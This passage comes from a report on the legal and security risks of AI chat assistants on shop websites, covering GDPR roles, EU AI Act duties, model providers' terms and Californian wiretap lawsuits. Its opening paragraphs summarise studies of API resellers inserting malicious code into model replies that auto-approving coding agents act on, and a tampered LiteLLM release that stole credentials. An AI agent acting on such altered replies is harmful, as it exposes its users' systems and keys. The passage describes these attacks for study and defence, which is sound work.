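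Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no inserted code in 3,332 replies. The two results are compatible, because if 2% of resellers insert code, as in the larger study, a sample of 20 resellers would include none that do about two-thirds of the time. The studies also sampled different services. Liu and colleagues bought from online marketplaces and collected free services from public communities, while Wu and colleagues chose English-language services that took cards or PayPal. Wu and colleagues also sent simple requests without credentials or working tools, so they would have missed an attack that starts only when there is something worth stealing.

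The damage is greatest when software acts on a reply automatically. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys, and strangers ran 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through them. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already acting without asking a person for approval. A shop's chat box can usually do less, but one that can issue refunds or change an address would carry a similar risk.

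In the same study, use of a leaked OpenAI key came to 100 million tokens. A router can seem legitimate to its customers while running on leaked keys, so a person who buys cheap access may unknowingly be using a key that is billed to a shop.

Honest operators can also install malicious software. In March 2026, somebody released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that businesses use to route requests to different models. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A plugin vendor that ran its own router to avoid unknown resellers could have exposed its keys by updating to either version.

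Liu and colleagues point out that no model provider signs its answers in a way that lets the customer check whether an intermediary changed them. They tested partial defences that customers can use, including blocking any action a fixed policy does not allow and keeping a log that nobody can rewrite. A provider's signature would reveal an altered answer and could confirm which model wrote it, but only if the customer's software checked the signature.

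A signature would not reveal a reseller that keeps a copy of the messages. The reseller could use the advertised model, bill correctly and return a perfect answer about order 4417 while storing the eczema message indefinitely, and none of these tests would detect it. The studies did not examine chat plugins, so it is unknown how many vendors buy from unofficial resellers, but a vendor that charges shops a flat fee and pays for every token has an obvious reason to consider a discount.

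## Who is responsible under statutes and contracts

In the EU, a plugin vendor that bought discounted access from an unofficial reseller would probably break the law as soon as it forwarded a shop customer's message, because the shop had never agreed to the reseller. EU law bases duties like this on a company's role, and a company can have one role under data protection law and a different one under the AI Act. US law relies more on companies' promises and contracts.

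### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller rather than the processor. The skin-care shop is the controller for the eczema message because it chose to answer customers through a chat box. In the vendor design, the plugin vendor is the shop's processor and the model provider is a sub-processor, a company the processor hires. In the own-key design, the shop deals with the model provider directly, so the provider is the shop's processor. The plugin's developer has no role if it receives none of the data, which MeowApps says is the case with AI Engine.

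These roles depend on who handles the data, not on who built the model. If the vendor uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic never receives a user's message, Amazon is the sub-processor and Anthropic has no role under the GDPR for that message.

Article 28 of the GDPR governs these relationships. The shop may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data, and a written contract must limit them to the shop's documented instructions. The processor must keep the data secure, help the shop answer customers' requests, delete or return the data when the contract ends, and submit to audits. It needs the shop's written permission to hire a sub-processor, must impose the same duties on that company, and remains liable to the shop if that company fails to meet them.

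If someone steals the messages, the companies that process them for the shop (the processors) must tell the shop (the controller) without undue delay. The shop then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. These rules do not require anyone to report a stranger who uses the chat box to write a computer virus, because that is not a data breach.

### How far the shop has to look

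In 2024, Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, how much a controller must know about a long chain of processors. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, the controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. The vendor should provide this list without being asked and keep it up to date.

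The shop can approve sub-processors in two ways. Under a specific authorisation, it approves each company for a particular task, and a request it does not answer in time counts as refused. Under a general authorisation, it accepts an initial list and can object to later changes. The vendor must actively inform the shop of each change.

Cobbe and colleagues describe companies that cannot see more than a step or two along the chain. The EDPB treats such ignorance as a failure to comply when the company is a controller. If the customer with eczema asks who received the message, the shop must normally name the companies. It can rarely claim not to know them, because the EDPB expects a controller to be able to find the names of its processors. The shop also needs the names if the customer asks it to erase the message, because it must then tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or would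 take disproportionate effort.

The shop must also check that each company offers sufficient guarantees, and repeat the check from time to time. It can send a questionnaire, rely on certificates and outside audit reports, or inspect the premises. The EDPB expects more thorough checks where the risk is higher, for example with health data. The shop may rely on what the vendor tells it about the model provider if the information seems complete and accurate, and it does not have to routinely collect the contracts between the two companies. For a small shop, this probably means reading the vendor's list of subprocessors and a security report, then asking about anything missing. Even this may be too much to expect of an owner who rarely checks whether the chat box is working.

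If the vendor sends the data to a model provider outside Europe, the vendor should document how the data stays protected there, and the shop should be able to show that document to its data protection authority. Some contracts also let a processor depart from the shop's instructions when a "law or binding order of a governmental body" requires it. The EDPB does not consider this wording illegal in itself, but it does not count as an instruction from the shop and is unlikely to be enough for data sent outside Europe. If a US authority ordered an American provider to keep the eczema message, the provider would still be accountable under the GDPR for doing so.

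### The shop with a Like button

Companies can also be joint controllers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019) concerned Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's Like button on its website. Opening a page apparently sent the visitor's data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop.

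The court held that Fashion ID could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, though it left the final findings of fact to the German court. It saw the arrangement as an exchange in which the button made the shop's goods more visible on Facebook and Facebook received data for its own commercial use. Fashion ID did not appear to be a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

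When the shop collected visitors' data, it therefore had to tell them who it was and why it was collecting the data. If it relied on consent, it had to get consent beforehand, but only for collecting and transmitting the data. If the companies relied on a legitimate interest instead, each needed its own.

The court applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of a controller has barely changed. The ruling fits third-party trackers on the skin-care shop's pages almost exactly, and it also fits an assistant whose supplier uses visitors' messages for its own purposes. If the owner pastes a free Google API key into the plugin and Google uses the conversations to improve its products, the shop gets free answers in return for giving Google the text. That exchange closely resembles Fashion ID's. The shop would share responsibility for sending the eczema message to Google, but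 not for what Google did with it later.

If the vendor and the model provider use the message only to answer the question, the shop is the sole controller. It is responsible for more of the processing than Fashion ID was, even though its suppliers do less with the data. The shop also has more control, at least formally, because the suppliers must follow its instructions.

### Whether abuse monitoring makes the provider a controller

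Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. Javadi and colleagues thought in 2020 that a provider that monitored its traffic for misuse would probably become a controller in this way. The EDPB has not settled the matter. Under its opinion, companies assess their own roles based on the facts, and an authority can then check that assessment.

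The argument for treating the provider as a processor is that monitoring is part of the service. A processor has to keep its systems secure, which requires checking some traffic, and the shop or vendor agreed to the monitoring when it accepted the contract.

That argument works for detecting a stolen API key, because the customer wants this too. It is weaker for checks that enforce the provider's own usage policy. The provider wrote the policy, chose the classifiers and decided how long to keep the text. The customer often cannot turn the monitoring off without the provider's approval, so it is hardly instructing the provider to monitor. The provider is probably a controller for these checks, and more clearly so if it also uses the flagged text to improve its classifiers.

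The newer systems that keep the text in the customer's storage and send alerts to the customer's staff look more like processing on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's version is harder to classify because OpenAI also receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to act against the account.

As a controller, the provider would need its own legal basis for the monitoring. For health data, such as the mention of eczema, it would also need to meet one of the narrow exceptions. It would normally have to inform the visitor too, although the GDPR does not require a controller to identify people solely to comply with it. The simplest solution is for the shop to state in its privacy notice that the model provider may check and keep messages for its own safety purposes, but the shop can only do this if someone along the chain has told it about the practice.

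### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, such as a chat box, and the general-purpose AI models inside them, such as Claude or GPT. It applies to companies that put either on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the two main roles under the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which means it decides whether and how to use the system but doesn't need technical control over it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act with final authority.

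In the vendor design, the vendor is the provider of the chat system and the shop is the deployer. The European Commission gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of a new system by modifying another company's system, for instance with new training data, and then putting it into service under its own name. The skin-care shop probably doesn't become a provider by uploading product pages for the assistant to search, since this doesn't train the system.

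It is less clear who the provider is in the own-key design. The shop's owner combines a plugin, a rented model and a system prompt, and the result appears under the shop's name. The European Commission treats an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use as a provider, and this looks fairly similar. The plugin's developer might be the provider instead, if the plugin counts as a complete AI system. But the Commission exempts free and open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves, and a plugin without a model might qualify. An owner who pastes their own key into WordPress may therefore have more duties under the Act than one who pays a vendor.

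### Telling visitors that they face an AI

Article 50 requires the provider of an interactive system to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. In the vendor design, this duty falls on the vendor. The law makes an exception when it is obvious that the system is an AI, but the European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt. Helpdesk chatbots, for example, do not qualify in the Commission's view.

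A plain label such as "You are interacting with an AI system" beside the input box would be enough in most cases. A statement in the terms and conditions would not be enough, nor would a notice that "services on this website use AI" or a vague word such as "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including health advice and complaints, so the conversation about eczema might need more than one notice.

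A shop could make its assistant seem human by telling it in the system prompt to call itself Anna from customer service. The European Commission expects providers to make sure people are informed that they are dealing with an AI, regardless of who deploys it, so a cautious provider would build in an AI label that shops can't remove.

The label does not have to name the model provider, so a visitor may learn that the shop uses AI and still not know that OpenAI received the message. That information belongs in the privacy notice that the GDPR requires.

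A visitor who gets no notice can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

The table gives each company's likely roles if the model provider receives the text and the shop serves customers in the EU.

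| Company | Role under the GDPR | Role under the AI Act | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, own-key design | Controller | Deployer, and possibly provider of the chat system | Inform customers about the use of their data; check the model provider; show the AI notice if it is the system's provider |
| Shop, vendor design | Controller | Deployer | Inform customers about the use of their data; know and check every processor; support its staff's understanding of AI |
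| Developer of an own-key plugin | None, if it receives no data | Provider, if the plugin counts as an AI system | Build in the AI notice, if it is the provider |
| Plugin vendor | Processor; controller for any uses of its own | Provider of the chat system | Follow the shop's instructions; list its sub-processors; build in the AI notice |
| Model provider | Processor in the own-key design, sub-processor in the vendor design; probably controller for enforcing its own rules | Provider of the model | Give documents to companies that build on the model; report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk |

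### What model providers owe the companies that use their models

A model provider still has duties for its model when another company builds a system on it, and that company takes on the duties for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

*Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires the model provider to document its model for the authorities and for companies that intend to build it into their own systems. *Annex 12*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the provider's acceptable use policies. A plugin vendor is entitled to these documents, but a shop that only deploys the vendor's system is not. Article 53 does not require the vendor to tell the model provider which websites use the model.

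Providers of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55. *EU AI Act*, an unofficial summary, puts the threshold at more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) used in training. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. But they can report only the incidents they learn about. If a shop's assistant gave dangerous advice about a medicine and a customer was badly hurt, the Act's incident rules would not require the shop or the vendor to tell the model provider, because an ordinary shop assistant is not a high-risk system.

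Vendors very rarely become model providers by adapting an existing model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For vendors that do not know that figure, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the limit as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

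System prompts and website searches involve no training, so they don't count towards the limit. Fine-tuning (further training on the vendor's own examples) does count. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of training text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of customer-service chat would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/550,000 of the higher fallback limit.

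### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It delayed some rules and added others, so the position in December is as follows:

- **Already in force:** the duties of model providers, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which began on August 2, 2026 with no extra time for older chatbots.
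- **In force since December 2:** for systems already on the market before August 2, the duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Newer systems have had to do this since August.
- **Also in force since December 2:** a ban on certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
- **Not yet in force:** the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25 on the value chain. They start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

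The Omnibus also softened the rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers, including the shop, must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Article 25 will matter when someone puts an ordinary assistant to a high-risk use. If the skin-care shop started using its chat box to screen job applicants, for example, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The vendor would then have to give the shop technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and most vendors will probably add that sentence to their terms. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model,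 to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of either rule punishable by fines.

The new ban on intimate images comes closest to a duty to look for misuse. It covers systems made to produce such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list abuse detection among the possible safeguards and require the provider to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A vendor whose chat box can generate or edit pictures therefore needs a way to notice abuse. A shop breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

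Supervision is divided too. The European Commission's AI Office oversees a system when the same company makes both the system and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When a separate vendor builds a chat box on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the vendor and the shop, and the Commission supervises OpenAI as the maker of the model. Data protection authorities supervise how all three handle personal data.

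The GDPR could change. The Commission proposed amendments to it alongside the Omnibus, but those amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Promises and service providers in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 its staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could violate this ban by breaking a privacy promise, wherever they made it. One example was secretly training models on customers' data after promising not to. The staff added that the FTC could make an offender delete the models as well as the data, as it did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum. The ban is law, though the staff's guidance on it doesn't bind the commission.

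The FTC's approach depends heavily on what a company has said. A shop that promises its AI provider keeps no messages takes a risk if the provider does keep some. Saying nothing about the provider is less risky, so a cautious owner has a reason to say as little as possible.

California's Consumer Privacy Act has roles more like Europe's. A business can pass personal information to a service provider under a contract that limits what the service provider may do with it. The service provider may not sell the information or use it outside its relationship with the business. However, the state's regulations allow it to use the information to protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, even if the contract does not mention this. A model provider that looks for misuse therefore has a stronger legal position in California than under the GDPR.

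The regulations also give a business a reason to check its suppliers. If it never enforces its contract or uses its right to audit, it may be unable to argue later that it had no reason to suspect a violation. But the law mostly covers companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, or those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households, so the skin-care shop is probably too small to be covered.

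Since January 2026, California has also required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar New York law, passed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws are aimed at catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Strangers using a chat box for free programming, or even to write an ordinary computer virus, is far below that level.

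### What the contracts pass down

The model providers' contracts contain more detailed rules for an ordinary chat box than any of these statutes. Visitors normally haven't agreed to those rules. The provider instead holds its customer responsible for what visitors do. If that customer is a plugin vendor, it must put the same limits in its own terms with shops or carry the risk itself.

The limits differ between providers, most visibly for children. In late 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited its use in websites aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from sending it personal data about children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent if that was higher. Anthropic allowed products for minors if the customer added safeguards. A skin-care shop popular with 13-year-olds could therefore break Google's terms just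 by installing a plugin that used Gemini, but might comply with OpenAI's terms if the plugin used an OpenAI model instead. If the shop's vendor chose the model, the shop might not know which rule applied.

Disclosure requirements also vary. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required public-facing chatbots to tell people they were talking to an AI. This rule covers visitors in countries with no equivalent of Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

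OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Unlike the question about order 4417, "Can I use this cream with my other prescription?" might call for such advice. If a shop lets its assistant answer, the vendor could be in breach of the policies, and only a good system prompt or a careful model would prevent that.

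In late 2025, Google's terms also required a paid account for any application offered to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Under the own-key design, the owner with the free key and European customers would therefore have been breaking Google's contract, as well as possibly sharing responsibility under the GDPR.

The provider can enforce its terms much more easily than the shop can enforce its own rights, because the provider can suspend the customer's access. The GDPR gives the shop a right to audit its processors, but a small customer will rarely get more than a standard report by an outside auditor. The shop can also object when the vendor adds a sub-processor. If the vendor goes ahead anyway, the shop can realistically only accept the change or remove the chat box.

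These contracts support the prediction that providers would make their customers responsible for visitors, but they do not show that anyone monitors those visitors. A vendor can accept responsibility for every conversation on 1,000 sites without reading any of them, and it may face no consequences until the provider complains.

### Where nobody has to look

Suppose a stranger's script uses a shop's assistant as a free programming tool. The GDPR requires the shop to check its processors, but not to watch for visitors who misuse the assistant. The AI Act requires the vendor to notify users that they are dealing with an AI, but the script ignores the notice. The model provider must reduce systemic risks, but a few hundred requests for Python code do not pose such a risk. In the United States, the FTC could act if a company promised to monitor its assistant and didn't, but few shops make that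 promise.

The visitor who asks for help making a computer virus is a more serious case, but the result is much the same. The model provider's usage policy forbids the request, and its classifiers may catch it. No statute discussed here requires the shop or the vendor to read the conversation, and a contract that makes them responsible for visitors may still let them decide how closely to monitor conversations.

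Javadi and colleagues worried in 2020 that a provider might avoid looking for misuse because knowing about it could make the provider liable. The EU's Digital Services Act has since eased this problem for online services that carry or store other people's content. Such services do not lose their protection from liability merely because they look for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. The Act also rules out a general duty to monitor everything they carry. It is unclear whether a chat assistant counts as such a service, because it writes its own answers.

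## What courts have decided about AI vendors that handle a website's conversations

Public authorities do most of the enforcement of the US privacy rules, so a customer who objects to an AI vendor reading a conversation has few ways to sue. Many have turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law against telephone tapping that lets individuals sue. Each violation can cost $5,000, according to *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025). If all 200 of the skin-care shop's daily conversations came from Californians and a court counted each as a violation, the potential cost would grow by $1 million a day.

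### A telephone law and a chat box

Section 631(a) of the Act makes it illegal to read a message, or try to learn its meaning, "while the same is in transit" without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Separate clauses prohibit using information obtained that way and helping someone else obtain it. Plaintiffs typically sue the vendor under the reading clause and the business that hired it under the helping clause.

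Under California case law, people cannot eavesdrop on their own conversations, but a third party who secretly listens in can be liable. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to others. The court found no violation because each speaker knew the other was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she talked to her former husband. California's highest court held that the husband had a valid claim against the friend. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an unannounced listener hear it live.

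An AI vendor is partly like the tape recorder and partly like the friend, because it works for the shop and does what the shop set it up to do, but is also a separate company that receives the customer's words as they arrive.

### The extension test and the capability test

Federal judges in California have mostly used one of two tests to decide whether a vendor is a tool or a third party. Under the extension test, the answer depends on whether the vendor used the data for itself. The test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a case about session replay software that FullStory supplied to Noom's website. Nobody alleged that FullStory had used the recordings for its own purposes, so the judge treated it as an extension of Noom.

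The capability test depends only on whether the vendor could use the data for another purpose. It comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in January 2023. Florentino Javier had filled in an online form for a life insurance quote while software from ActiveProspect recorded his keystrokes and clicks. Judge Charles Breyer reasoned that the Act already has a clause about using intercepted information, which would add nothing if the reading clause also required use. He also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the friend planned to do with the information.

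Breyer still dismissed the claim because Javier had sued too late. He therefore set out a test but did not find that the software had broken the law, although judges in later cases sometimes write as if he did.

Suppose the shop's contract forbids its chat vendor to train on conversations or reuse them in any other way. Under the extension test, a vendor that keeps this promise is a tool, and the customer with eczema loses unless there is evidence that the vendor broke it. The result is less certain under the capability test, because a vendor that can read the messages could also copy them despite the contract. A judge would have to decide whether the contract's ban counts as a limit on the vendor's capability.

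The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises businesses either to disable and prohibit training on recorded conversations or to tell people at the start that another company runs the AI agent. It warns that some courts may require both. Even with a ban on training, it would be unclear how to treat abuse monitoring, which partly serves the model provider's own purposes.

### Callers who reached an AI

The best-known AI cases concern telephone calls, but the vendors' role is much like that of a chat vendor. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Misael Ambriz had called the phone company Verizon, which used a Google service to answer customers, transcribe their calls and suggest replies to human staff. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim on June 20, 2024, because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was acting as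 Verizon's agent. A skin-care shop's vendor could not use this defence, since the shop is not a telephone company.

Lin allowed an amended complaint, which also covered calls to other businesses, including a home improvement chain. On February 10, 2025, she let the case proceed. According to the law firm Goodwin, Google had argued that its service was like a tape recorder and that it could train its models on the calls only with its business customers' permission. Lin applied the capability test. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's terms let it use the data if a business customer agreed, which made it plausible that Google had the capability.

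A contract that bans reuse outright would give the shop's vendor a better argument than Google had. Lin also found it plausible that Google read the calls in transit, because it allegedly learned their contents before its client did or at the same time. That reasoning fits the vendor design. In the own-key design, the message reaches the shop's server first. The model provider could therefore argue that forwarding it is closer to repeating a conversation than to letting someone listen in, although the software forwards it almost immediately.

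In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on August 11, 2025 to dismiss Eliza Taylor's claim. Taylor had phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza, and gave her name, address and card details to an automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's. ConverseNow operated the voice, and its website advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month.

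Illston also chose the capability test, but Taylor would probably have passed the extension test too, because she alleged that ConverseNow actually used the calls to improve its product. The same is true of *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which another California judge let a claim against a call analysis company proceed on November 17, 2025 (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). The choice of test mattered most clearly in *Ambriz*, because the plaintiffs did not allege that Google had trained on their calls.

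Taylor also brought a claim under section 632, which bans recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent. ConverseNow argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but Illston pointed to the name, address and card details. She contrasted the case with one against Home Depot, in which a customer had used an online chat to ask about products and pending orders. The judge in that case found no expectation of confidentiality. The question about order 4417 looks like the Home Depot chat, but the mention of eczema makes a claim of confidentiality much stronger.

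### Chat software in court

Judges have ruled differently on website chat, largely because plaintiffs have alleged different things. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the judge rejected the first complaint in 2023 because it did not show that Salesforce could use the chats for anything other than serving its client. A revised complaint succeeded in 2024 after the plaintiff added details about Salesforce training AI models on the chats. Claims over the chat features of American Eagle, Hot Topic and other retailers failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything other than serving its clients.

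This makes a vendor's own marketing important. If the skin-care shop's vendor advertises that every conversation makes its AI smarter, a customer who sues can base the necessary allegation on that statement. The customer has little basis for the allegation if the vendor says nothing about how it uses conversations.

A company may also be sued for helping its vendor eavesdrop, and the outcome can depend on what the company knew about the vendor's conduct. In March 2025, a judge dismissed a claim against the supermarket company Kroger, whose chatbot came from Emplifi. Stiehl and colleagues report that the plaintiff could not plausibly show that Kroger knew of any wrongdoing, partly because Emplifi had publicly denied collecting data for the training of new chatbots. A similar claim against Ford had survived in December 2024 because Ford's vendor advertised that it monitored billions of visitor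 sessions a month and combined the data.

Kroger therefore benefited from its ignorance, whereas EU regulators expect a controller to know its processors. In California, a small shop that never reads its vendor's website might have a better defence than one that reads it carefully and keeps the chat box, though that defence would weaken once a customer complained.

### What one judge decided after seeing the evidence

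These rulings on AI phone agents all came at a stage where the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide only whether the alleged facts would break the law. The rulings therefore do not establish that Google or ConverseNow trained on anyone's call.

*Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* concerned the same ActiveProspect software as *Javier*, this time on a life insurance form on Prudential's website, and came before the same judge. By the time Breyer (2025) ruled for the defendants on April 17, 2025, he had sworn testimony about how the software worked. It recorded visitors' clicks and typing and stored an encrypted replay on ActiveProspect's servers. ActiveProspect could not search the replays by visitor. A few of its employees could open customers' accounts and watch the replays, but the evidence showed that they did so only to fix problems.

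Those employees' access counted against ActiveProspect under the capability test, even without any sign that the company had used the data for its own purposes. This suggests that a contract banning reuse may not protect a chat vendor whose support staff can read conversations.

ActiveProspect won anyway, because nobody showed that it had read the messages in transit. Breyer held that reading a message requires trying to understand its meaning. According to Inside Class Actions (2025), he found that nobody could understand the recorded data until the software later reassembled it into a replay.

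The order describes the Prudential software as code that recorded a form, although Stiehl and colleagues call it a chatbot. The difference matters because an AI assistant has to interpret a message to answer it, so its vendor would have trouble arguing that nothing interpreted the eczema message until later. The vendor could still argue that the message was no longer in transit when the model processed it. *Taylor* does not settle this for websites, because Illston treated voice calls and online chats as factually different.

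Plaintiffs have found it harder to prove these cases than to start them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) groups *Torres* with *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a dispute over the chat feature on a shoe company's website. The defence won both at summary judgment, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the *Converse* ruling in July 2025.

### Whether anyone was harmed

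A plaintiff in a US federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury, not just a violation of the law. On August 26, 2025, the Ninth Circuit dismissed *Popa v. Microsoft* for lack of standing. Popa had sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law over Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool. The court noted that she had not identified any embarrassing or otherwise private information that Clarity collected, and compared the tool to a shop clerk who watches customers.

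Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that *Popa* could make the capability test unusable in federal court, because being able to misuse data is not an injury. But the test only decides whether a vendor counts as a third party, and the injury can be the secret listening itself. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, the plaintiff had called a dental clinic whose phone service, from RingCentral, allegedly transcribed and analysed the call with AI. On January 13, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found that secret listening closely resembled an old form of privacy violation and was enough for standing.

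Lisota lost for a different reason. She had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers that intercept messages in the ordinary course of business. The judge decided that transcription and analysis were essential to a phone service sold as AI-powered, and contrasted this with intercepting messages for targeted advertising. The judge left her free to try again. The ruling does not settle whether RingCentral would win under California's law, which has different exceptions.

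Later California rulings suggest that the sensitivity of the data matters a great deal. In July 2026, a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Gemini's access to users' email, chats and video meetings. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had not given enough detail about the data Google accessed. They have since amended their complaint. In October, another judge dismissed a tracking case because the information was not sensitive enough, according to Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*. A shopper who had typed only an order number might lose for the same reason, but one who had mentioned a skin disease would have a stronger case.

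Plaintiffs can also avoid federal court. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, October 2026) describes one such case, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*. A woman called a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent. She alleges that SoundHound kept her name and card details to improve its models. She was notified that the call "will be recorded", but not that another company would receive it. She sued in a California state court, where the rules on standing can be less strict, and made only state-law claims.

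*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in federal court, concerns software that transcribes online meetings without appearing as a participant. Federal law generally allows interception if one person in the conversation consents, and Granola's user does. Chamberlain argues that this consent does not count if the interception is meant to commit another wrong, such as breaking California's law. No court had ruled on these arguments in either lawsuit when Bleicher and Landis wrote.

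| Case | Date of ruling | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | June 2024 | Allegations | Dismissed: telephone company exemption |
| *Ambriz v. Google* | February 2025 | Allegations | Proceeds: Google could use the data |
| *Torres v. Prudential* | April 2025 | Evidence | Defendants win: no reading in transit |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | August 2025 | Allegations | Proceeds: vendor could use the data, and allegedly did |
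| *Popa v. Microsoft* | August 2025 | Allegations | Dismissed: no concrete injury |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | November 2025 | Allegations | Proceeds: vendor could use the data, and allegedly did |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | January 2026 | Allegations | Dismissed: ordinary course of business |
| *Thele v. Google* | July 2026 | Allegations | Dismissed: no concrete injury; complaint since amended |

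### Whether the capability test catches ordinary software

Companies object that a test based on capability could classify ordinary suppliers as eavesdroppers, because almost any online service could misuse what passes through it. An email host, a help-desk program or a cloud database, for example, can technically copy a customer's words. Goodwin warns that the *Ambriz* ruling may expose companies to liability even if they only provide a service and never use the data for their own benefit. Vendors also have less reason to promise not to use the data if the promise does not help them in court.

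Plaintiffs reply that the law protects people from an unannounced listener, regardless of what the listener does with the information. In a case about session replay on Papa John's website, the plaintiff argued that exempting vendors would let a business consent on its customers' behalf, although California requires consent from all parties. Under the extension test, plaintiffs must also describe how a vendor used their data before they can see any of the vendor's records. A vendor that discloses in its privacy policy that it trains on conversations may therefore be easier to sue than one that does so without telling anyone.

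The capability test fits the wording of the Act better, because the Act treats reading and using as separate offences. The objection about ordinary software is also weaker than it seems, because being a third party does not by itself make a vendor liable, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Taylor*. The plaintiff still has to show that the vendor intended to intercept the conversation, and *Torres* shows how hard it can be to prove that the vendor read the words in transit. But those protections may come only after years of litigation that a small plugin vendor could not afford, even if it would eventually win.

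### Trackers and the 2026 change to the law

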